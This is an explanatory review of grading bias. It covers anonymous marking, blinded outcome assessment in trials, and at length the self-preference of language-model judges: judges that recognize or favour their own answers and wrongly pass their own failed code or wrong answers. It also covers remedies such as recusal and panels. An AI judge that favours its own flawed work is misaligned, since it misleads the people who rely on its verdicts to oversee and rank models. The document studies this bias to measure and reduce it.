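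*Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* (2014) reports an experiment in which 159 university graders marked the writing quality of the same short email from a student. Some had first watched a video of her giving a good talk, some had watched her give a poor one, and the rest, the anonymous condition, had seen no video. Marks were 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after the good talk than after the poor one, a small difference that was significant only after the researchers adjusted three extreme marks. Graders who had seen no video gave marks in between, as expected if anonymity prevents bias, but their marks did not differ significantly from those of either other group.

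Records from one UK university show much less benefit from anonymity. Hinton and Higson (2017), in *A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking*, analyzed the marks of 30,674 students there. The university began marking exams and coursework anonymously in 2005–06, and the study compared students who had left before the change with students who joined after it. Examiners can't mark oral exams anonymously, so the oral marks show what happened to the gaps without anonymity. The table gives the gap in average marks between groups, in percentage points, before and after the change.

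| Gap | Written exams | Coursework | Oral exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| White students above Black students | 6.6 → 5.3 | 4.1 → 2.3 | 7.0 → 2.5 |
| White students above Asian students | 4.6 → 2.6 | 2.9 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 2.1 |
| Women above men | 4.7 → 3.2 | 3.3 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gaps narrowed by two points or less. The gap between White and Black students narrowed more in oral exams than in written work, so something other than anonymity must have contributed. Hinton and Higson suggest better teaching, examiners who had become more aware of their own biases, or students who trusted the system more. The other two gaps narrowed more in written exams than in oral ones, so anonymity may have had a small effect. Their regression estimates differ somewhat from these simple averages and show the gap between White and Asian students in coursework widening slightly. Hinton and Higson conclude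 that anonymous marking had a negligible effect on the gaps.

### How bias can exist without a group gap

These results are compatible. The records show the gap between two groups' average marks, which is the difference in the quality of their work plus any difference in how graders treat them. The experiments keep the work the same, so they measure only the difference in treatment. Anonymity can remove only that part of the gap, so the gap will hardly change if most of it comes from other causes, such as schooling or exam stress.

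Much of the bias in the experiments also concerns individual students rather than groups. Suppose graders add 2 marks for students they think well of and take 2 away from the rest, and every ethnic group has the same proportion of each. Anonymity would remove a 4-mark difference between a favoured student and another who wrote the same answer, but the gaps between group averages would stay the same. A university that judged the policy only by those gaps would see no benefit.

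Bias can also raise a group's average marks while hurting it at the pass mark. Chowdhury, Klauzner and Slonim (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, copied 101 real exam scripts from three courses at an Australian university, put randomly chosen names on the covers, and paid 14 graders to mark them. Graders in the same course marked the same scripts under different names, and none knew it was an experiment. Scripts with Chinese names got slightly higher marks on average than the same scripts with White names. But at the boundary between passing and failing, they were up to 26.1 percentage points less likely to get a mark just above it. Comparing only average marks would not reveal this harm, which falls on the students for whom a mark matters most.

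In two of the courses in the same study, students with Chinese names averaged 14.1 and 6.6 marks below students with White names, according to the university's records. The graders' average bias can't account for those gaps, because in the experiment a Chinese name raised marks slightly on average.

Chowdhury and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which bias based on a name or background was small. Graders in India marked children from lower castes 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, and teachers in Germany marked essays with Turkish-sounding names 0.10 standard deviations lower. A Dutch experiment found no difference. On an exam with a standard deviation of 11 marks, 0.10 standard deviations is about one mark. An effect that small would be hard to detect in twelve years of records because the students and the teaching were also changing.

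Most of these experiments have no correct mark to compare with. When the same script gets different marks under two names, at least one mark must be wrong, but the experiment can't identify which. So these experiments show that anonymity makes marking more even, but not that it makes marking more accurate.

### Assessors in clinical trials

Clinical trials come closer to testing correctness, because a patient's condition is a fact that the assessor can get right or wrong. Some patients receive a new treatment and others don't, and an assessor records how each patient is doing. Knowing which treatment a patient received is like seeing a source label on an answer, and a blinded assessor doesn't have that information.

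The strongest evidence compares blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trial, which rules out differences between trials as an explanation. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a systematic review, found three such studies of outcomes with two possible values. Together they suggest, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessors probably overestimate the benefit of a treatment. In one more study, of subjective outcomes measured on a scale, unblinded assessments made treatments look better by 0.2 standard deviations (95% interval 0.1 to 0.4). The review also compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials that didn't, using more than 1,500 trials for each type of outcome. The results pointed the same way, but with low certainty.

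The effect seems to depend on how much judgment the outcome requires. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that odds ratios from unblinded assessment were 0.64 times those from blinded assessment. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, so a value below 1 means that the treatment appears to help. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would be expected to find about 0.51, a much larger benefit. The 0.64 estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.96. When the review combined four analyses that mixed objective and subjective outcomes, the corresponding figure was 1.01, or no detectable effect.

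According to *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, unblinded assessors are unlikely to bias the assessment of death from any cause, which is the clearest objective outcome. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that earlier reviews found unblinded assessment exaggerated treatment effects by 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

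Other research does not fit this pattern. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* compared trial results with reviewers' ratings of trial quality. It found that lack of blinding can bias the results of trials with subjective outcomes, but that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable. It also found no clear difference in bias between types of outcome. It may have found a smaller average bias partly because many different reviewers rated the trials, and their inconsistency would blur any real effect, a problem that comparisons within a single trial avoid.

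The bias from unblinded assessors could also plausibly run in either direction. An assessor who hopes a new treatment works may see improvement that isn't there, and one who distrusts it may miss real improvement. These errors could cancel out in an average over many trials while still distorting each trial, so a small average effect doesn't make it safe to leave assessors unblinded in any one trial.

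This evidence still has a gap, because blinded assessors make mistakes too. An unblinded assessor who expects the treatment to work could be right more often if it does. But the trial is meant to test whether the treatment works, so relying on that expectation assumes the answer.

### Checking whether the grader can still tell

Graders may still recognize an author after the name is removed. The simplest check is to ask them to guess. Zhu and colleagues asked workers in the blind condition which text a human had written. The workers were right about 50% of the time for rephrasings and persuasive passages, as expected by chance, and 56.9% of the time for summaries. Zhu and colleagues conclude that workers couldn't tell the texts apart, but 56.9% is well above chance for 1,800 guesses. The AI summaries were longer on average (44 words against 36), which might have been a clue.

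This rate gives an estimate of how many graders recognized the author, if we assume that a share *k* of guesses comes from real recognition and the rest are coin tosses. The share of correct guesses is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice that share minus one. For the summaries, *k* is about 14%. True labels lowered the AI summaries' share of the choices by 15.8 points when everyone saw them. If the 14% who recognized the author reacted the same way, the AI summaries' share would fall by only about 2 points. The blinding on this task was therefore imperfect but removed most of the label's effect.

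A few graders may recognize AI text easily without raising the average much. If one grader in ten always recognized it and the others guessed, the overall rate would be only 55%. Finding those graders requires many guesses from each person, but Zhu and colleagues let each worker judge at most three pairs per experiment. Someone guessing on 20 pairs would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a person who does that well can probably recognize AI text.

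The timing of the guess also matters. Zhu and colleagues asked for it before the preference, which made workers think about authorship before they judged the text. In Haverals and Martin's blind condition, nothing in the instructions or on the screen mentioned AI. A team that wants a guess without influencing the verdict should record the verdict first, then ask for the guess, and reveal the author only at the end.

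A correct guess doesn't prove recognition, either. A grader who believes that AI writes more smoothly may attribute the smoother text to AI and be right. Asking graders how they knew can help separate recognition from assumption. Comparing the verdicts of graders who guessed right with those of graders who guessed wrong can also help, because a wrong guess works much like a false label that the grader supplied. Zhu and colleagues found a statistical relation between workers' guesses and their preferences, but their test doesn't show the direction of that relation.

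### Expert readers and the style that remains

Trained readers seem to react to traces of AI writing that others ignore. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. The passages were compared blind by 28 readers with training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers' odds of choosing the AI passage for writing quality were 0.13, or roughly one to eight. The general readers preferred the AI passages, with odds of 1.82.

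A program that detects AI text flagged 97% of those AI passages and none of the human ones. Trained readers were much less likely to choose passages with high detection scores, but general readers didn't penalize them. The trained readers may have recognized AI writing and marked it down, or they may have disliked the same features that the detector picks up. Stylistic features, especially cliché density, accounted for only 16.4% of the link between detection scores and the trained readers' preferences. The experiment doesn't show whether recognition or some other weakness in the writing explains the rest.

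After the models were trained further on each author's complete works, the same trained readers preferred the AI passages instead, with odds of 1.87 for writing quality, and the detector flagged only 3% of those passages. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that expert judges chose the human text in 82.7% of comparisons before this training and the AI text in 62% after it.

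The researchers also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which texts came from AI. Many were shocked, which suggests they hadn't recognized the AI texts they had preferred. Some began to question the standards they had just applied. If they had graded the texts again then, they might have judged the same words differently, so a test that reveals authorship should record every verdict beforehand.

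Whether graders stay blind to authorship therefore depends on the graders as well as the text. Testing whether general readers can recognize one model's writing provides little evidence about whether experts can, or whether general readers could recognize the next model's.

Chatbot Arena reveals the models' names only after a visitor votes. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that the site had collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. Because visitors ask their own questions, the votes cover a much wider range of requests than a fixed test does. Hiding the names stops a famous name from directly influencing the vote, but a visitor who knows a model's habits may still recognize its style. Revealing the names after every vote could help regular visitors learn those habits.

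## Measuring whether model judges prefer their own answers

Removing names doesn't hide an answer's style, so a model judge may still favor its own answer in a blind test. The judge could recognize its own writing, or it could favor text that is easy for it to predict, as its own tends to be. Its answer could also be better, and researchers have to rule that out before calling the preference a bias.

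### Recognizing its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles from two collections. Each model then saw two unlabeled summaries of the same article, one its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it chose which summary it had written and which was better. The researchers averaged the results over both orders because the models often reversed their choices when the order was switched (25% of the time for GPT-4 and 89% for Llama 2).

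All three models identified their own summaries more often than chance, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 distinguished its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two GPT models. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely labeled any summary as its own, even those it had written.

To test whether recognizing their own writing causes models to prefer it, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate. Their preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly as they got better at recognizing them, and training on one collection of articles carried over to the other.

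Panickssery and colleagues take this as support for a causal link but acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove one. The two prompts are also similar, since each shows two summaries and asks the model to choose one. Training a model to pick its own text when asked "which did you write?" might simply teach it to pick that text whatever the question.

Other copies trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, fell on the same line. But two of the controls are uninformative. A model trained to always answer "1", or to answer at random, scores about 0.5 on both measures once the orders are averaged, whether or not recognition causes preference.

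### Favoring predictable text

A judge can favor its own writing without recognizing it. *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a given text. A perplexity of 4 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model usually gives its own answers low perplexity, so a judge that favors predictable text will tend to favor its own answers.

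Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used answers from Chatbot Arena to test whether predictability explains self-preference. They sorted pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and counted how often each judge chose the more predictable (lower-perplexity) one. Most of the judges did so more often than human voters. For four of the six open models, the judge's own answers won about as often as other models' answers with the same difference in perplexity. On this account, judges prefer their own answers because they prefer predictable text.

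GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference in the study, but the explanation remains untested on it because its developer doesn't release the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. The six open models were small and dated from 2023. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored predictable answers more than people did, but the Chatbot Arena data contained none of their own answers for comparison.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) offers indirect evidence about whether GPT-4 prefers its own answers. The researchers used GPT-3 to compute the perplexity of summaries written by a range of older systems, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. The summaries that GPT-4 scored highest were more predictable than the ones experts scored highest. GPT-4's scores also fell as the source articles became less predictable, which has nothing to do with the quality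 of a summary, and the experts' scores showed no such pattern.

Predictability doesn't fully explain what judges prefer, though. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge, M-Prometheus-14B, chose between answers in different languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity was only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge still favored English answers over Chinese ones.

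### When the judge's answer deserves to win

Wataoka and colleagues measured GPT-4's self-preference by comparing its verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference between these rates gives a self-preference score of 0.52, where 0 means none.

A perfect judge could get nearly the same score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 pairs out of 100, and voters choose the better answer 90% of the time. They will choose GPT-4's answer in 82 pairs, and it will be the better one in 81 of them. They will choose the rival's answer in the other 18, and it will be the better one in only 9. A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with the voters on 81 of the 82 and 9 of the 18, so its self-preference on this measure is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49.

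Those assumptions are realistic. Voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of the real pairs. Two voters who each err independently 10% of the time would agree 82% of the time, close to the 81% agreement among MT-Bench's labellers when ties were excluded. The score of 0.52 may therefore reflect little favoritism.

Measuring favoritism properly requires knowing which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the judge's average vote for itself minus the share of pairs it deserves to win. Three quantities determine it:

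- *Acc* is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
- *LSP*, legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- *ILSP*, illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.

The judge's average vote for itself is Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP. Subtracting Acc gives

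Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

Here (1 − Acc)·ILSP is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and Acc·(1 − LSP) is the share in which it wrongly picks the other answer. Suppose Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.35 and LSP is 0.9. In 100 pairs, the judge's answer is better in 60, and the judge picks it in 54 of those. Its answer is worse in the other 40, and the judge picks it in 14 of those. The judge picks its own answer 68 times in total, but that answer is better only 60 times, so the bias is 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08.

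A judge with zero bias can still be inaccurate. With the same Acc, an ILSP of 0.3 and an LSP of 0.8 give a bias of 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. The judge awards itself 60 wins, the number it deserves, but it is wrong on 24 of the 100 pairs.

A positive bias also doesn't prove favoritism. A judge that picks answers at random has an ILSP and an LSP of 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − Acc. If its own answers are better in only 20% of pairs, its bias is 0.30, which looks like strong self-preference even though its choices don't depend on authorship. If its own answers are better in 80% of pairs, its bias is −0.30, which looks like a preference for other models' answers.

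### Questions with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks, whose answers can be checked without human votes. Eleven open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered the questions and then compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judges saw no names, graded each pair in both orders and gave a one-letter verdict without written reasoning.

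Models that solved more problems were also better at spotting the right answer, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in knowledge and 0.90 in programming. The stronger models voted for themselves more often, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these votes were mostly legitimate. In mathematics, when exactly one answer was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was correct about 97% of the time.

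That percentage makes strong models look like fairer judges than they are, because their answers are seldom the wrong ones. If a judge wrote the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs and voted for itself every time, 95% of its votes for itself would be legitimate, even though it never evaluated the answers.

Pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right are more revealing. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer in 86% of these pairs for mathematics and 73% for knowledge. Stronger models tended to do this more often than weaker ones in both subjects, though the trend was less pronounced in programming. Llama-3.3-70B matched Qwen2.5-72B in knowledge but chose its own wrong answer only 34% of the time in mathematics, so the tendency varies between model families.

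The 86% figure is fragile because it is an average that weights the seven rivals equally, and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 100% of the time against five of them. Most of those five were weak models that probably solved very few of the problems Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, so their 100% rates probably rest on few examples. When Roytburg and colleagues measured the same judge on the same problems, it gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54%, based on 20 examples.

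Self-preference tracks correctness on questions the judge can answer, but becomes harmful on questions it can't. Part of this harm can be explained without favoritism, because a judge can make the same mistake twice. A model that wrongly got 20 when solving a problem will probably get 20 again when grading it, and will then prefer any answer that ends in 20, whoever wrote it.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

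Roytburg and colleagues designed a test that separates favoritism from poor judging. They start with a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, and record how strongly the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the same rival on that question, and record how strongly the judge votes for the substitute. Finally, they subtract the second vote from the first. The question is equally hard in both comparisons, but the judge can favor its own answer only in the first.

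They applied the test to 16 judges and nine datasets, rerunning four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. The table gives results for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. A panel of three other models decided which answer to each instruction was better. The figures are average votes in percent. The middle column is the vote for the judge's own answer minus the difference the paper reports.

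| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 32.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |

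Under earlier methods, Qwen2.5-0.5B has the worst self-preference in the table, but it gives worse answers about half its vote whoever wrote them, which is close to chance. Under the newer method, self-preference falls from 43.5% to 22.9% for Gemma-2-9B and from 22.3% to 11.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, about half of the earlier figure in each case.

Most other results shrank much more. Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference, on average, to the judge's uncertainty. This matches the average reduction across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside the news summaries. That average includes reductions of more than 100%, where the judge preferred the substitute to its own answer. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. With the summaries included, 28 of 54 combinations still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answer, so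 about half of the earlier evidence lost its significance.

The test may remove more than uncertainty. The judges split their votes about as evenly for the substitute as for their own answer, with a correlation of 0.85, which fits the idea that hard questions leave them unsure. But a judge can also be confidently wrong about both answers, and the subtraction removes those votes too.

The test is most convincing when answers are either right or wrong. Summaries vary in quality by degrees, so a substitute can lose to the same rival as the judge's own summary and still be much better than that summary. In the rerun of the 2024 summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the substitutes 18 to 23 points more than their own summaries. But GPT-4's substitutes came from much newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better written. The result casts doubt on the original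 finding but isn't good evidence that GPT-4 undervalues its own work.

### Whether the remainder grows with model size

*Beyond the Surface* (2025), the source of the AlpacaEval answers and labels, compared models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones tended to show less self-preference. It used the bias formula above, subtracting the panel's judgments from the judge's, which gives a high bias score to a small model that writes weak answers and judges by guessing. In the table's Qwen2.5 rows, the substitute test reverses the trend. Larger judges voted less often for worse answers of any kind, but a larger share of those votes went to their own answers.

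The next table gives the difference, in points, on three sets with checkable answers: MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (knowledge) and MBPP+ (programming).

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 12.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.1 | −12.6 | −0.3 |
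| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −2.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 | 23.3 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

On MMLU, the difference rises with model size in all three families. On MATH500, it rises unevenly for Qwen2.5, whose larger judges made only 20 to 30 mistakes each, and is negative for every Llama model. Size can't be the only cause, because Gemma-2-9B, a small model, had the largest difference on AlpacaEval.

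Larger judges might also look more self-preferring because their mistakes are harder to spot. A 72-billion-parameter model's wrong answers are usually well argued, while a substitute from a weaker model may contain an obvious mistake. The judge would then favor its own answer because it is better argued, regardless of who wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by drawing substitutes only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen2.5-32B's difference fell from 11.6 points to 3.9 (standard error 3.9), so it may be zero. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9. The fairer match removed a large part of the remaining difference for these two judges, although the researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on how they choose substitutes.

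Another check used only substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. If a judge favored its own answer only because it was repeating its mistake, it should favor these substitutes just as much. Yet Qwen2.5-32B still favored its own answers by 11.8 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9, both more than three standard errors above zero. Something in how these models explained the answer must have caused the remaining preference. These checks are only a rough guide, because their baseline figures don't match the main results for every judge. Gemma-2-27B, for instance, averages −6.8 here but is positive on all three sets in the table.

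### Newer judges and yes-or-no criteria

Those judges date from 2024 or earlier. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge decided whether an answer met a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. On two of the three test sets, a program checked the criteria, so the researchers knew which ones each answer had failed.

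They measure how often the judge marks a criterion as met when the answer actually fails it. They divide this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, and HealthBench covers medical conversations. HealthBench has no checkable answers, so they use a majority vote of five models instead.

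| Judge | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 on LiveCodeBench is alarming, but it multiplies a low error rate, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts there were correct. For example, if GPT-5 wrongly passed 1% of the tests that unrelated models failed, it would wrongly pass about 20% of those it failed itself. On IFEval, the 95% interval for GPT-5's ratio runs from 0.48 to 2.53, which includes 1, the value for no self-preference. Only two of the 12 judges had ratios there that differed significantly from 1.

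The repeated-mistake explanation fits GPT-5's result well. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when writing code, it will probably misread the problem again when grading that code. To check whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to judge, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. The ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero only in the easiest. This check controls for mistakes that judges in general miss, but not for mistakes that GPT-5 makes both as author and as judge. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to wrongly pass failures by GPT-oss-120B, a related model, as failures by unrelated models, and related models may share misreadings as well as style.

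They also tested recognition and predictability on the nine open-weight judges. Among each judge's most predictable answers, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48, so predictability did not fully explain the extra credit judges gave their own answers. On HealthBench, the ratio was only 1.03. When the judges had to guess whether they had written an answer, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for answers they thought were their own and 0.72 for the rest.

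That looks like strong support for recognition, but a judge might label an answer as its own because the answer looks right, and mark its failed tests as passed for the same reason. The label would then reflect apparent quality rather than authorship. Checking whether judges are equally generous to other models' answers that they wrongly label as their own would help separate the two explanations.

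Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than the panel did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. The panel already ranked GPT-5 first of the 12 models by 8 points, so the extra points did not change its rank. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points and underrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 6.9. The panel put Gemma about 6 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemma's own scores would put it about 12 points ahead.

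There is less evidence about models released in 2026. The ten judges in the blind story task by Chae and colleagues showed no clear self-preference on average, but the task had no right answers, so it can't test whether they would still favor their own wrong answers.

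## Ways to reduce self-preference and their effect on accuracy

Most remedies for self-preference make a judge vote for its own answers less often. That improves its accuracy only if the votes it stops casting were mostly wrong. Let *Acc* again be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is the better one. Suppose a remedy lowers the judge's votes for itself by *x* where its answer is worse and by *y* where its answer is better. Its accuracy then changes by

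(1 − Acc)·*x* − Acc·*y*

If the judge's answer is better in 75% of pairs, the remedy improves accuracy only when *x* is more than three times *y*. Self-preference is therefore hardest to correct in strong models without losing accuracy.

### Barring a judge from its own family

The simplest remedy is recusal, meaning a model never grades its own answers. It takes no extra effort if another judge is available, and it prevents a judge from favoring its own answers. But a judge may also favor answers from other models in its family, which share its developer and often much of its training.

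In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family, using four open-weight families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge graded text it had written. For Llama's answers, support from the same-family judge was 3.4 points higher than support from the other three judges. For the other families' answers, the difference was 7.6 to 8.4 points.

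Self-preference is easy to mismeasure. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families suggests that Qwen favors its own family by 16 points and Yi by about zero. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. When the comparison holds the answers fixed, both judges favor their own family by 7.6 points. The effect also remained after controlling for human verdicts, though the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. Adjusting for how predictable the judge found each answer reduced the effect by 61%.

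Evidence of self-preference in other judges is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own model families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, rescored its results without the judge from each chatbot's own family and found no family advantage.

That comparison needs care because removing one of three judges changes what counts as a majority. If each judge independently passes 80% of answers, a majority of three passes 89.6%, but only 64% pass when both of two judges must approve. *DistressBench* therefore compared each drop in score with the drop expected from losing a judge, and the drops for the Anthropic and Google models were within 0.004 of the expected values.

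*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also reports little sign of favoritism. Three judges decided whether an AI reviewer had caught an error inserted into a scientific paper. When they disagreed, the judge from the reviewer's own model family was the lone dissenter about a quarter of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. This overall share is weak evidence, though, because favoritism would make that judge dissent less often when both others saw a catch and more often when neither did.

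A stricter rule bars judges from grading any model in their own family. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on a user's own task, requires every judge to come from a different vendor than the model it grades. This keeps family favoritism out of the scores. But if each model faces a different set of judges, a model with lenient judges gains an advantage unrelated to its answers. Teams can avoid this by using only judges from families that have no model in the test, if those families include good enough judges.

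Replacing the strongest judge on pairs that include its own answer can reduce accuracy more than its self-preference does. Suppose its answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. It votes for itself on 68 of those 70 and on 12 of the 30 where its answer is worse, so it is right on 68 + 18 = 86 pairs. If it would have been right on 90 without self-preference, the bias lowers accuracy by four points. If the best available replacement is right on 80% of pairs, whether or not the original judge's answer is better, using it lowers accuracy by another six points.

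The replacement may not produce a much better ranking either. The strong judge gives itself 80 wins when the correct number is 70. The replacement gives it 56 + 6 = 62, because random mistakes pull any win rate toward one half. With labeled pairs, a team can correct the win rate, though not the 20 wrong verdicts. If the replacement is known to be right 80% of the time on both kinds of pair, the true win rate *w* satisfies 0.62 = 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*), which gives 0.70.

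Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a trade-off of this kind on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate than Llama 4 Scout overall and on pairs that included the judge's own answer, but less accurate on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong. They don't report separately how accurately Scout graded pairs that included DeepSeek-V3's answers, which a team considering recusal would need to know. The case for recusal is strongest where missing the judge's own mistakes matters most, as when one copy of a model checks another copy's work for cheating.

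### When judges and models make the same mistakes

Even with recusal, a judge from another developer may not be neutral, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models regardless of developer. When one model's answers were used as the key for grading the others, weaker models scored too high, especially those from the same developer, because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. Stronger models scored too low because the key marked their right answers wrong on questions the grading model had missed.

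In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in judges that read full answers. Nine open judges marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers separately measured each judge's similarity to each model by how much their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions overlapped beyond what their accuracy would produce. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after controlling for the graded model's accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65).

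In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. This can happen without favoritism, because a judge tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself. All nine judges were open models from 2024, but Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities increased.

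### What a panel can average out

In a panel, several models vote on each answer. With three judges, the one from the same model family as the answer's author decides the result only when the other two disagree. If those two agree on 80% of pairs, favoritism by the third can change at most 20% of the panel's verdicts. Each added judge requires one more call per pair.

Panels can also be more accurate than a single judge, but that depends on which pairs each judge gets wrong. The table gives the majority vote's score for three judges who are each right on 80 of 100 pairs, under four invented patterns of error.

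| Where the judges' 20 errors fall | Pairs the majority gets right |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 89.6 (expected) |
| 14 on the same pairs for all three, 6 on pairs only that judge gets wrong | 86 |
| All 20 on the same pairs | 80 |
| Each error shared with exactly one other judge | 70 |

In the last pattern, whenever one member is wrong, another makes the same mistake, so the panel is wrong on 30 pairs although each member is wrong on only 20.

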